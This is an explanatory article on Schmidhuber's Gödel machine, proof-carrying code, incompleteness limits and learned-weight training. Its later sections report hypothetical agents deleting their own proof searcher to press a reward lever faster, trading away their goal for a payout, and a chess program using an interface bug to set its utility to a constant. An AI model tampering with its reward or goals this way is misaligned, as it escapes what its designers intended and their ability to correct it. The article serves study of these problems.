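# The Gödel machine and proof-carrying self-modification

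## Self-rewriting programs, formal proofs and learned weights

A Gödel machine is a computer program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved mathematically that the rewrite is useful. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2003. *Gödel Machines* explains that the design was inspired by the self-referential formulas that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It is the best-known case of a wider rule called proof-carrying self-modification, under which a system may change itself only if the change comes with a formal proof that a checker accepts. Today's leading AI systems hold most of what they can do in billions of learned numbers, and no one can yet apply the rule to changes in those numbers, partly because of logic and partly because of the way people build and train AI.

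### Machines that design better machines

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs a better AI system, which designs a better one in turn, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). If a machine far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity, it would also surpass them at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity. It could therefore design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

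A program can modify itself without improving. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of a computer virus that scrambles its own code to escape detection but becomes no more capable. Other programs do improve themselves, but soon reach a limit. A program that speeds up other programs, applied to its own source code, might become 20% faster on the first pass and 3% faster on the second, then stop improving after a few more. Recursive self-improvement requires a system to improve its ability to improve itself, and in 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this stricter sense of self-improvement to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on "seed AI" in the 2000s, and treats the Gödel machine as its most exact mathematical form.

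People still disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group in October 2026 that set out to list the conditions for going ahead with it and soon found that its members meant different things by the term. Conitzer thinks the process is already under way if the term covers humans carrying out some of the steps while AI speeds up the rest. The AI company Anthropic defines the term more narrowly, as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and its *When AI builds itself* said in June 2026, "We are not there yet". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the self-improvement loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, so it doesn't need a single program that edits itself.

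The choice of definition matters little for the question of proof, because under every definition a new system at some point replaces an old one, and someone or something has to decide whether to allow the change. A proof that the new system is better would be about the strongest ground for that decision.

### What a formal proof is

A formal proof is a finite list of statements in a precise symbolic language. Each statement either is an axiom, which is assumed without proof, or follows from earlier statements by a fixed inference rule. For example, one rule lets you write "B" if you have already written "A" and "if A then B". The last statement is the theorem. The axioms and rules together make up an axiom system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, an algorithm must be able to check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step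 applies a rule correctly.

This makes proofs easy to check. A checker goes down the list one line at a time and needs neither ingenuity nor an understanding of the subject. Finding a proof is harder. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings that are 100 symbols long, so nobody finds interesting proofs by trying every string. Good provers, human or machine, skip nearly all of them. Even so, for any consistent axiom system that includes ordinary arithmetic, no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. If a search has run for a year without success, there may be no way to tell whether it will ever finish.

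Consistency and soundness of the axioms matter when a machine acts on what it proves. An axiom system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a machine that relied on one could justify any rewrite. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove false statements about the world. For example, the axioms might include the false claim that a memory chip never loses a bit. This claim may not contradict any other axiom, yet the machine could use it to prove, without a faulty step, that a harmful rewrite is a good one.

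Gödel's two incompleteness theorems limit what such systems can prove. The first is that any consistent axiom system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic has statements in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

The first theorem is always about one particular system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls it a misunderstanding to conclude, as readers often do, that some truths are beyond all proof. A statement that one system cannot prove is trivially provable in another that adds it as an axiom, though the new system will have gaps of its own. The second theorem is also relative to a system. A stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is consistent, but this does not show that the stronger one is consistent. The theorems do not apply to every system. An axiom system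 for the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication has no gaps, though it can express very little.

A machine that changes itself only on proof must reject any good rewrite whose benefit its axioms cannot establish. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem affects whether one version of a machine can trust the next, and the closely related Löb's theorem makes that problem more acute.

### Code that carries its own proof

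In the 1990s Necula and Lee, two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, based an engineering method on the fact that checking a proof is easier than finding one. An operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the whole machine, sometimes has to run code from an untrusted source. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), they asked how the kernel could verify that such code was safe without monitoring it at every step. In January 1997 Necula presented the general scheme and the theorems behind it in *Proof-Carrying Code*.

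The receiver of the code first publishes a safety policy, a formal statement of what counts as safe. The supplier writes a program, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the program and the proof together. The receiver uses the program itself to compute the exact statement that needs proving, which Necula calls the verification condition, and then checks that the attached proof is a valid proof of that statement. If it is, the receiver runs the program at full speed. The receiver has to trust its own policy and a small checker, but not the supplier. If someone tampers with the program or the proof in transit, the check nearly always fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe.

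A very small program shows what such a proof looks like. The array `a` has `n` cells, numbered from 0 to `n` − 1, and the program reads them in turn:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    read a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The policy requires every read to fall inside the array, so 0 ≤ i < n must hold whenever the program reads `a[i]`. The loop may run a million times, and a proof that covered each pass separately would be far too long. The supplier instead states a loop invariant, a fact that holds each time the program returns to the top of the loop. Here, 0 ≤ i is enough. It holds at the start because i is 0, and if it holds at the top of one pass, it holds at the top of the next because the pass only adds 1 to i. At the moment of the read, the invariant gives 0 ≤ i and the loop's test gives i < n, so the read is inside the array.

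If the programmer had typed `i <= n` by mistake, the last step would fail, since i ≤ n does not imply i < n, and the receiver would reject the program. The proof also depends on a correct description of the machine. The processor that Necula and Lee used adds numbers modulo 2⁶⁴, so adding 1 to the largest number it can hold, 2⁶⁴ − 1, gives 0. In this loop i + 1 never exceeds n, so the sum cannot wrap around if n fits in the register, but a complete proof has to include that step.

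Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, short programs that select which network messages an application should receive. Each proof was checked once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than those produced by established safe methods. Their software found all the proofs without human help, but the filters contained no loops, and they still counted automatic proof generation among the most serious obstacles to wide use. Necula names the invariants as the main difficulty in general. A supplier can sometimes avoid this difficulty by adding a test to the program, such as comparing i with n just before each read, which makes the proof easy but slows the program. Necula doubted that direct verification would work for programs of realistic size and had more hope for compilers that produce a safety proof while compiling the code.

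Proof-carrying self-modification applies the same rule to a system's own successor. The current version acts as the receiver and installs a proposed new version only if its checker accepts the accompanying proof. A program can satisfy Necula's policy by reading every cell of the array correctly, even if it then computes nonsense, whereas a Gödel machine needs a proof that the new version is an improvement. In Necula's scheme, the checker belongs to the receiver and the code being checked has no influence over how it works, but a system that may rewrite any part of itself may also rewrite its checker.

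### Weights and gradient steps

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a guess that has held up well. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a text in numerical form, into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions, with simple non-linear operations in between. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. Programmers write the code that does this arithmetic, which is fairly short, but training produces the weights, which determine what the network does.

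Training works through small corrections. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. For each weight wᵢ, calculus gives the slope of the loss L, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, and a gradient step moves every weight a little way downhill:

new wᵢ = wᵢ − η · ∂L/∂wᵢ

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step.

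Suppose a network has only two weights, both 0.5, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. For the input (1, 2) it gives 1.5, but the desired answer is 2. With squared error as the loss, the slopes are −1 and −2, so a step with η = 0.1 changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.7, and the output for (1, 2) becomes 2. Changing the weights also changes the outputs for other inputs. For (3, 0), the output rises from 1.5 to 1.8, though the training example contained no information about that input.

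Large networks behave in the same way. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that about 99% of the weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The stored weights can still look almost unchanged, because many systems keep a copy in a 16-bit number format that cannot register a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.5, that threshold is about 0.002, so a correction of one millionth is lost to rounding, and shifting the stored value would take about two thousand such corrections in the same direction. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise reports that the full-precision update can change nearly every weight while about 99% of the 16-bit copy stays the same.

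How many of a model's stored weights change over a whole training run depends on the training method. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning had left between 68.5% and 96% of the stored weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given examples, had left only 6% to 15% unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), using a comparison better suited to the 16-bit format, found that 36% to 92% were unchanged after reinforcement learning and typically 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. So a single training step at full precision changes all the weights, and supervised fine-tuning changes most of the stored ones, but reinforcement learning leaves many of them unchanged.

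This does not make a weight update much more like an edit to a line of code. In one model with 70 billion weights, Mukherjee and colleagues found 95.2% unchanged, which still leaves more than three billion altered weights, spread over nearly all the layers of the network. They found that they could retrain only those weights, with the rest frozen, and arrive at almost the same model, but they knew which weights to pick because they had already done the full training once.

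A line of code also has a purpose that someone can state. In the array program, changing `i < n` to `i <= n` breaks one identifiable step of the proof and leaves the rest intact. No one has written down what a particular weight is for, or an invariant that its new value must satisfy, so a proof about the update would have to cover the behaviour of the whole network.

To modify itself by proof, a system built from learned weights would need a formal objective that defines "better" as exactly as a condition like 0 ≤ i < n. Yampolskiy notes that this is awkward for general-purpose software, where a gain in one area may come with a loss in another. The system would also need proofs that a searcher can find in time. Necula and Lee managed this for short programs without loops, but each training step produces a new network, and a proof about the previous network may not apply to the new one. Finally,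 the system would need grounds to trust its next prover, since each rewrite it accepts may replace the prover that checks later rewrites. If the new prover uses the same axioms, the old one cannot prove even that those axioms are consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

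## How the Gödel machine works and what its theorem proves

Schmidhuber's design runs two programs on one computer. A problem solver interacts with the outside world, though it need not do this well. Meanwhile, a proof searcher looks for a proof that some rewrite of the software, which includes the searcher itself, would be useful. Both programs are part of a single piece of code, which Schmidhuber calls p in *Gödel Machines*.

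### The parts of the machine

The computer runs once, in steps t = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to a final step T, which the designers may not know in advance. Its memory at step t is a string of bits, s(t), and the state of the outside world is Env(t). Within the string, `time` holds the number of the current step, x holds the inputs from the environment, and y holds the outputs, such as control signals for a robot. Another part of the string holds p. A rewrite can change p and nearly everything else in the string, but not the parts reserved for the hardware, such as `time` and x.

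At step 1, p contains an initial solver, e(1), which can be any existing method, such as a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The solver can keep learning in its own working storage without proving anything, for example by training a neural network with gradient steps. Only rewrites of p need proof, and the design's guarantee covers only those rewrites.

The searcher stores its working data in a scratch area and builds its current proof, one theorem at a time, in a variable called `proof`. The variable `switchprog` holds the candidate rewrite, a program that would change p if it ran. A single bit, `switchbit`, starts at 0, and the machine sets it to 1 when it goes ahead with the rewrite.

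### The axioms and the utility function

Everything the searcher can prove follows from an axiom system that is itself stored in p. The system has six kinds of axiom.

| Kind | What the axioms describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next | Unless the program jumps, the instruction pointer goes up by 1 |
| Reward | What computation and outputs cost, and which inputs count as reward or punishment | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1 |
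| Environment | How the world may respond to outputs | The current input always identifies the state of the environment |
| Uncertainty and strings | Standard arithmetic, calculus, probability theory and rules for handling strings | The usual laws of probability |
| Initial state | The contents of memory at step 1, including p | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | The overall goal | The formula for u below |

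The axioms can describe p even though p contains the axioms, because the axioms need only a rule for reconstructing the initial memory, not a copy of themselves. Schmidhuber points out that a program can likewise include a routine that prints the whole program.

The goal takes the form of a utility function, and Schmidhuber's standard example is

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

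Here r(τ) is the reward at step τ, a number that the machine receives as an input, and the sum runs from the current step to the last. The vertical bar means "given", so the calculation starts from the present memory s and the present state of the world Env. E_μ is the expected value, an average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities under the distribution μ. Suppose two steps remain. The first will certainly bring a reward of 1, and the second will bring 4 with probability one quarter and 0 otherwise. Then u = 1 + ¼ · 4 = 2.

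If the designers do not know μ, the axioms specify a set M of distributions that contains it. A theorem about the future can then begin with "for every μ in M", so that it holds whichever distribution is the real one. However, the machine can prove less when M is larger.

Because the sum stops at T, the machine has limited time to collect reward. If a rewrite takes a thousand steps to install, the machine loses whatever reward it would have collected in those steps, and the proof search also takes time. Designers can choose another formula, such as worst-case reward or reward per unit of time, as long as they can state it formally, though any such formula may leave things out, which is a separate problem.

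### Six instructions for building a proof

The searcher does not write proofs directly. It runs short programs called proof techniques, which write them. A proof technique can read any part of the memory and do ordinary arithmetic, but it can affect the proof and the candidate rewrite only through six special instructions:

- `get-axiom(n)` adds the n-th axiom to the proof.
- `apply-rule(k, m, n)` takes theorems number m and n from the proof so far, combines them by inference rule number k and adds what follows. If the rule does not fit, the machine stops the proof technique.
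- `delete-theorem(m)` removes a theorem to free storage, after which later steps cannot use it.
- `set-switchprog(m, n)` copies bits m to n of the scratch area into `switchprog`, which makes them the candidate rewrite.
- `state2theorem(m, n)` reads bits m to n of the memory and adds their contents to the proof as an observed fact with a time label.
- `check()` tests whether the last theorem justifies running `switchprog`.

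The machine can write proofs only with these instructions, and none of them can add an invalid step, so it doesn't need to check a finished proof separately. In Necula's proof-carrying code, by contrast, the receiver checks a proof that arrives from outside.

`state2theorem` turns an observation into a theorem, which is unusual for a logical system. The machine could in principle derive its current memory contents from the initial state and the hardware axioms, but running a program is often the fastest way to find out what it outputs. The instruction also lets proofs use inputs from the outside world. In Schmidhuber's example, a call at step 7,770,000 yields the theorem that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The machine used the 5,555 steps in between to check that the bits were safe to read and to read the clock. `state2theorem` does nothing for values that change while the machine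 reads them, such as the pointer to the current instruction.

### The target theorem

The searcher is looking for one kind of statement, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁) ]

Here t₁ is a particular step in the near future. On the left side, s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1) means the memory at that step with `switchbit` set to 1, regardless of its actual value. The right side uses the same memory with `switchbit` set to 0. The world, Env(t₁), is the same on both sides, so they differ only in the bit that decides whether `switchprog` runs. Proving the inequality therefore proves that switching at t₁ yields more utility than continuing with p unchanged.

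The time stamp is needed because checking takes time. Suppose a proof technique proves the inequality for t₁ = 9,000,000 and calls `check()` at step 8,990,000. The instruction first confirms that the last theorem has the right form, and then that enough steps remain to set `switchbit` before t₁. If so, it sets the bit to 1, waits until the clock has passed 9,000,000 and transfers control to `switchprog`. If too few steps remain, it leaves the bit unset, and the searcher has to find a proof with a later t₁. No other instruction can set `switchbit` or start `switchprog`.

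Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >. A machine that uses it will change itself as soon as it can prove that the change will do no harm.

### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's main result, the Global Optimality Theorem, addresses the concern that a machine that accepts the first improvement it can prove could settle for a modest rewrite and miss a much better one it would have found later. The theorem applies to any utility function that designers can formalise, provided the axiom system is consistent. Under these conditions, whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, starting the present `switchprog` has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one.

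The proof is short. At t₁ the machine can either run the present `switchprog` or leave `switchbit` at 0 and keep searching. The right-hand side of the target theorem is the utility of everything that would follow from the second option, including every rewrite the searcher would later find and carry out. So if waiting for a later rewrite were better, the inequality would be false, and, Schmidhuber concludes, a consistent system could not prove it.

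For example, suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per step. Rewrite A would delete the searcher, take 10 unrewarded steps to install, and then earn 1.5 per step. Switching to A is worth 990 × 1.5 = 1,485. Suppose also that after another 100 steps the searcher would find rewrite B, which takes 10 unrewarded steps to install and then earns 2 per step. Waiting is worth 100 + 890 × 2 = 1,880, so the target theorem for A is false. If the searcher would need 700 steps to find B, waiting is worth only 700 + 290 × 2 = 1,280, and the target theorem for A is true.

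There may also be a program C that would earn 5 per step. If this searcher would never find C, or never prove that C is worth installing, C adds nothing to the value of waiting, and the switch to A still counts as globally optimal. The theorem compares a rewrite only with what this searcher, with these axioms and this much time, would do if it carried on, not with all possible programs. Schmidhuber himself says that the optimality is relative to the machine's resources and to the initial searcher its designers chose. With a poor searcher, waiting is worth little, so even a mediocre rewrite can be globally optimal in this sense.

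The same comparison makes target theorems hard to prove, because the machine has to show that switching is worth at least a certain amount and that waiting is worth less. In the example, an axiom capping reward at 2 per step would show only that waiting is worth at most 2,000, which is too weak to justify A. The machine would have to prove that its own searcher will not find B soon. That requires reasoning about which theorems its own axioms will yield in future, and the Löbian obstacle affects this kind of reasoning.

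A rewrite can remove the searcher or the rule that requires proofs. Schmidhuber (2009) argues in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* that the theorem still covers later changes, because the utility of the first rewrite already takes into account every later change it makes possible. If the new program were going to ruin itself after a week, the loss would appear on the left-hand side of the target theorem. The same argument covers a rewrite that replaces the utility function with one that gives huge rewards for nothing, since the machine has to justify the replacement by the present utility function. All the protection therefore comes from the first proof. If that proof rests on a false axiom, the new program may no longer contain anything that would catch the mistake.

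### Why consistency is not enough

The last step of Schmidhuber's argument is that a consistent system could not prove a false target theorem, but in general a consistent system can prove false statements. Soundness would rule this out, but both the original theorem and the 2009 version assume only consistency.

A Gödel machine can prove a false target theorem even if its axioms are consistent. A standard example of a consistent system that proves something false is the usual axioms of arithmetic plus one more, which states that a proof of 0 = 1 from those axioms exists. If arithmetic is consistent, the added axiom is false, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem arithmetic cannot refute it, so the enlarged system is consistent too. Suppose a Gödel machine whose lifetime has no end uses this system. Its environment offers a reward of 1,000 for finding a proof of 0 = 1, provided that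 the search starts at t₁, and the machine can earn at most 10 in any other way. The machine can prove that the search will succeed, and therefore that switching to it is worth more than carrying on. It then switches, searches forever and earns nothing.

The argument does hold when the comparison is a finite computation that the axioms settle. If the same machine ran for only a million steps, anyone could determine whether the search succeeds in that time by working through the steps. Even a weak system of arithmetic proves every true statement of this kind. The proof in *First Incompleteness Theorem*, a text on MIT's website, relies on this fact. The enlarged system would therefore prove that the search does not succeed in that time, and since it is consistent, it could not also prove that the search does. Consistency is enough here, provided that the axioms fix the lifetime, the initial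 memory, the hardware and the behaviour of the environment.

The Gödel machine reasons about itself and the world as its axioms describe them, so a false axiom about the hardware can lead to a wrong answer or a contradiction. Suppose the axioms imply that a certain bit is 0 at some step, but the bit has flipped. `state2theorem` then adds the theorem that the bit is 1. This contradicts the axioms, and from a contradiction the machine can derive any target theorem.

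Because physical hardware makes errors, Schmidhuber suggests as a partial remedy that a realistic Gödel machine treat its statements about hardware as probable rather than certain. A prediction with a probability below 1 does not contradict an observation that fails to match it, so a flipped bit need not make the system inconsistent. But the probabilities can be wrong, and the machine would then prove false claims about expected reward without reaching a contradiction.

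### How long the search takes

Trying all proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The Gödel machine's first searcher, which Schmidhuber calls Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS), instead searches through programs that write proofs, called proof techniques. A short program can write a very long proof, for instance by applying the same rule a million times in a loop, so BIOPS can find some long proofs quickly.

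BIOPS gives each proof technique w a prior probability P(w), which is higher for shorter programs, and works in phases numbered i = 1, 2, 3, .... In phase i, it runs each technique with P(w) ≥ 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱ · P(w) steps, then undoes that technique's changes to the scratch area. The total number of steps allowed roughly doubles with each phase, and more probable techniques get a larger share.

A technique with a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰ might need a million steps to produce a target theorem. It gets only 2¹⁹ steps (about 524,000) in phase 39, but succeeds in phase 40, when it gets 2²⁰ (about 1,049,000). Because the prior probabilities of all techniques add up to no more than 1, phase 40 takes at most 2⁴⁰ steps in total, and the earlier phases combined take fewer than that. The machine therefore finds the proof within about 2⁴¹ steps, or 2.2 trillion, not counting the time for undoing changes.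 Each extra bit in the technique's length halves its prior probability and so doubles the total.

At a billion steps per second, 2.2 trillion steps take about 37 minutes. But if the language has 16 equally likely instructions, a technique with a probability of 2⁻²⁰ is only five instructions long. A technique of fifteen instructions that also needs a million steps has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, which raises the limit to 2⁸¹ steps, or about 77 million years at the same speed.

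Schmidhuber proves that BIOPS is optimal in a limited sense. If some technique can prove theorems of difficulty k in f(k) steps, BIOPS needs at most a constant times f(k). The constant is roughly 1/P(w), which is about a million for the five-instruction technique and about 10¹⁸ for the one with fifteen. Big-O notation, the standard notation for running times, omits this constant because it does not grow with k, but the delay still lowers utility if the utility function counts lost time.

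The machine can get around these constants in two ways. The searcher is part of p, so the machine may prove that a faster searcher is worth installing, after which the old constants no longer apply. If a rewrite leaves the searcher in place, the searcher can keep the successful proof technique and spend half its time on programs that begin with it. In both cases, the slow search still has to find the first proof. *Gödel Machines* ends with the practical question of which useful theorems designers should add as axioms so that the machine does not have to prove them from scratch.

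### Rewrites that may be easy to prove

Some target theorems may have short proofs. Schmidhuber's main example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. The machine only has to prove whether switching or waiting has the higher utility, and it can do this without calculating either one. Installing the new subroutine takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime and the gain lasts for the rest of it, so the switch may be easy to justify.

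Even this proof would need two more facts. First, the new subroutine must return the same results as the old one, or results at least as useful. Necula and Lee proved only that their packet filters were safe to run. Second, the axioms must imply that a faster search leads to more reward, which would not be true in an environment where acting early reduced the reward.

In another example, the machine starts with a solver that needs a very long preparation phase before it does anything useful, while the environment gives a reward each time the machine presses a lever. If the axioms are simple enough, a short proof shows that the machine should stop preparing and start pressing. If nothing else in its environment ever gives a reward, the machine may go on to delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, to press faster. Schmidhuber confirms in *2006* (2007), where he summarizes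 the design, that a rewrite can be globally optimal even if it destroys the searcher.

Schmidhuber expects small rewrites to be easier to justify than complete ones. If a household robot has an empty fridge at 8 pm and the shops close at 8:30, it may be able to prove, without planning its route or the next day, that it should leave now. At the other extreme, a machine with a lifetime of 100 years might prove that it should spend the first ten building faster hardware. Schmidhuber describes all these cases informally and does not write out a full proof of a target theorem for any of them.

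### From Levin's search to the Gödel machine

The Gödel machine combines ideas from several earlier systems. Each of those systems had a part it could not rewrite or relied on tests where the Gödel machine requires proof.

The oldest is universal search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. It runs all programs side by side, giving a program of l bits a share of 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, until one of them outputs a solution. If the best program has l bits, the search takes at most about 2ˡ times as long as that program would take alone, including the time to check its answer. BIOPS applies the same scheme to proof techniques. Universal search tests the outputs of programs without proving anything about the programs themselves, so it suits problems whose answers are quick to check, such as factoring a number. It cannot find the behaviour that earns the most reward over a lifetime, because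 testing a single behaviour would take the whole lifetime. It also cannot change its own search procedure.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, brought in proofs. Hutter's algorithm, which Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH, starts from a formal specification of a problem and spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs. It looks for those that show that some program meets the specification and always finishes within a stated time bound. Another 10% goes on calculating these bounds for the input at hand, and the remaining 80% on running the program with the best bound so far. If p is any program with such a proof, and t(x) is its proved time bound for input x, then HSEARCH solves the problem in at most

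5 · t(x) + d · (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

steps, where d and c depend on p but not on x. The factor of 5 is remarkably small, but c is not. It contains the factor 40 · 2ˡ⁺¹, where l is the length of the proof in bits, so for a proof of 1,000 bits, about as long as this line of text, c is more than 10³⁰². Schmidhuber quotes Levin on constants of this kind: "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite."

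HSEARCH goes through proofs in a fixed order that it can never improve. It also has to prove a program correct for every possible input, even if the user cares about only one. A Gödel machine could in principle prove that a better search order is worth adopting, and it has to prove only what matters for its own utility.

Hutter also designed an agent that acts in an unknown environment to earn reward. The ideal version, AIXI, is not computable. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a computable version, AIXI(t,l), which considers programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn. A program that overstated its reward could always be chosen, so AIXI(t,l) first examines all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate. In each cycle it then runs all the remaining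 programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. The first stage takes time proportional to L² · 2ᴸ for proofs of up to L bits, and each later decision takes time proportional to 2ˡ · t. Hutter acknowledges that the agent will miss a good program if the proof that it never overestimates is too long or does not exist. As in HSEARCH, the prover and the rule for choosing between programs are fixed.

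Two of Schmidhuber's systems could change some of their own methods, but they relied on tests. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes OOPS, which solves a sequence of tasks and stores each successful program so that later programs can copy or extend it. It spends half its search time on programs that begin with the most recent successful program. In one experiment, OOPS worked for a week on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, but could not solve it for more than three disks. Schmidhuber then trained it on an easier task, writing n ones followed by n twos, which it learned in about 0.3 days. Two or three days later it had found a program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks, and it tested the program on up to 30, which takes more than a billion moves. The program began with a few instructions that changed the probabilities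 of the instructions after them, which made the search about 1,000 times faster. So OOPS could adjust part of its own search, but only within a fixed scheme. It also needs an environment that it can reset after each failed attempt, which a physical robot may not have.

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, described a learner that ran without resets and could change its own way of learning. From time to time, a fixed procedure called the success-story algorithm reviewed the changes. It kept a change only if the average reward per step since that change was higher than the average since the previous surviving change, or since the start if there was none. Suppose a learner made its first change at step 60, when it had earned 20 units of reward, and has earned 50 by step 100. It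 has averaged 30/40 = 0.75 since the change and 0.5 over its whole life, so the change stays. If it has earned only 60 by step 200, it has averaged 40/140 ≈ 0.29 since the change and 0.30 over its life, so the algorithm restores the old settings.

This method needs no axioms about the environment and no proof search, and it worked on tasks where standard reinforcement learning failed. But it evaluates a change only after the learner has tried it, and it assumes that changes that have helped so far will keep helping. Schmidhuber and colleagues also note that the method cannot guarantee steadily rising reward. The Gödel machine would in theory give a much stronger guarantee, since it requires a proof before it makes a change. None of its software would be fixed, because it could revise even its prover.

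### The limits that Schmidhuber concedes

Schmidhuber accepts that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to the machine. Even with unlimited time and memory, it must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. *Gödel Machines* adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine will never prove any target theorem, and discusses related results by Rice and Blum. A real machine is more limited, because it can use only improvements it can prove within its own time and storage. In all these cases, the machine keeps running its first solver.

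Schmidhuber replies that these limits should not worry us, because humans cannot do much either when a rewrite's usefulness has no proof. He is right if he means that humans working from the same axioms could not find a proof, but people often improve things without one. An engineer who measures a new program on a thousand typical tasks and finds it 20% faster has good reason to install it, even if nobody can prove it will be faster on the next thousand. The success-story algorithm accepted changes based on the same kind of evidence.

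A Gödel machine could use such evidence too. `state2theorem` can bring the test results into a proof. Because the target theorem concerns expected utility, the machine would have to prove only that, given these results, the new program has the higher expected reward. That proof needs axioms specifying how strongly a thousand past tasks count as evidence about future ones. Schmidhuber allows the machine to change its axioms only if it can prove from the old ones that the change is useful, so its designers have to supply adequate axioms about evidence before it starts.

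## Writing the objective and the world as axioms

A Gödel machine can prove that a rewrite raises its utility only if its designers have written down what utility is. This is easy for some tasks, including two examples from *Gödel Machines*. In one, the machine must find a short round trip through all the nodes of a network before a deadline. Its only reward comes at the last step and equals 1 divided by the length of the best route it has found, or 0 if it has found none. In the other, it must prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its reward is 1/t if it produces and checks its answer in t steps. A simple program can measure a route or check a proof, so these formulas fully define the tasks. Most of what people want from AI is harder to write down, and a machine that acts in the world also needs axioms about the world.

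### Rewards, costs and possible environments

The reward axioms have to list every penalty that matters, as well as every reward. Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 3 for each delivery and a penalty of 0.1 for each motor command. A delivery that takes 20 commands has a net reward of 1, and one that takes 40 has a net reward of −1. If the designers left out the motor penalty, the machine could produce a valid proof that both routes are worth taking.

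Schmidhuber's options for the environment axioms range from very weak to very strong. At the weak end, the set M of possible distributions contains every distribution that a computer could calculate from the history so far. At the strong end, the designers know exactly what the environment will do.

Very weak axioms are likely to be true, but hardly any target theorem follows from them. For any rewrite that would change the machine's outputs, one of the computable environments gives the full reward as long as the outputs match the old program's, and nothing after the first difference. The machine cannot use past inputs to rule this environment out, because the outputs have not differed yet. A theorem that has to hold for every μ in M is therefore false for any such rewrite, unless the rewrite saves enough computation to make up for the lost reward.

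Stronger axioms allow more proofs but may be false. Schmidhuber describes a robot that needs at least a litre of petrol per hour, searches for hidden depots to refill its tank, and earns reward in proportion to how long it survives. Suppose its designers add the false axiom that someone refills one particular depot every night. The robot can then find a valid proof that looking for other depots wastes fuel and that it should delete the code for doing so. After this rewrite, if the depot holds 500 litres and nobody refills it, the robot will run out of petrol within about three weeks.

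### Higher utility and what people wanted

A target theorem establishes that utility goes up, but people may still dislike the result, even if every axiom about the world is true. For example, the lever-pressing machine deletes most of its software, including the proof searcher. If its designers wanted a capable robot and used lever presses only as a first lesson, the proof is still valid, because the axioms don't include that larger goal.

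The machine may also replace its utility function if the change scores higher under the old one. This could be harmless, for example if the new function ranks all options in the same order but takes less time to calculate. But suppose a machine can earn at most 500 in the rest of its life, and someone offers it 1,000 immediately if it adopts a different goal. The exchange is worth making under the old function, and afterwards the machine will pursue the new goal. Schmidhuber's rule protects the total that the old function measures, which may not be what the designers intended.

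Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied when an agent would change its own goals in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, the agent in their model chooses an action and the utility function or policy (its rule for selecting actions) that it will use at the next step. Their example is a chess program rewarded for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with the constant 1, the highest possible value. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it calculates the value of the future.

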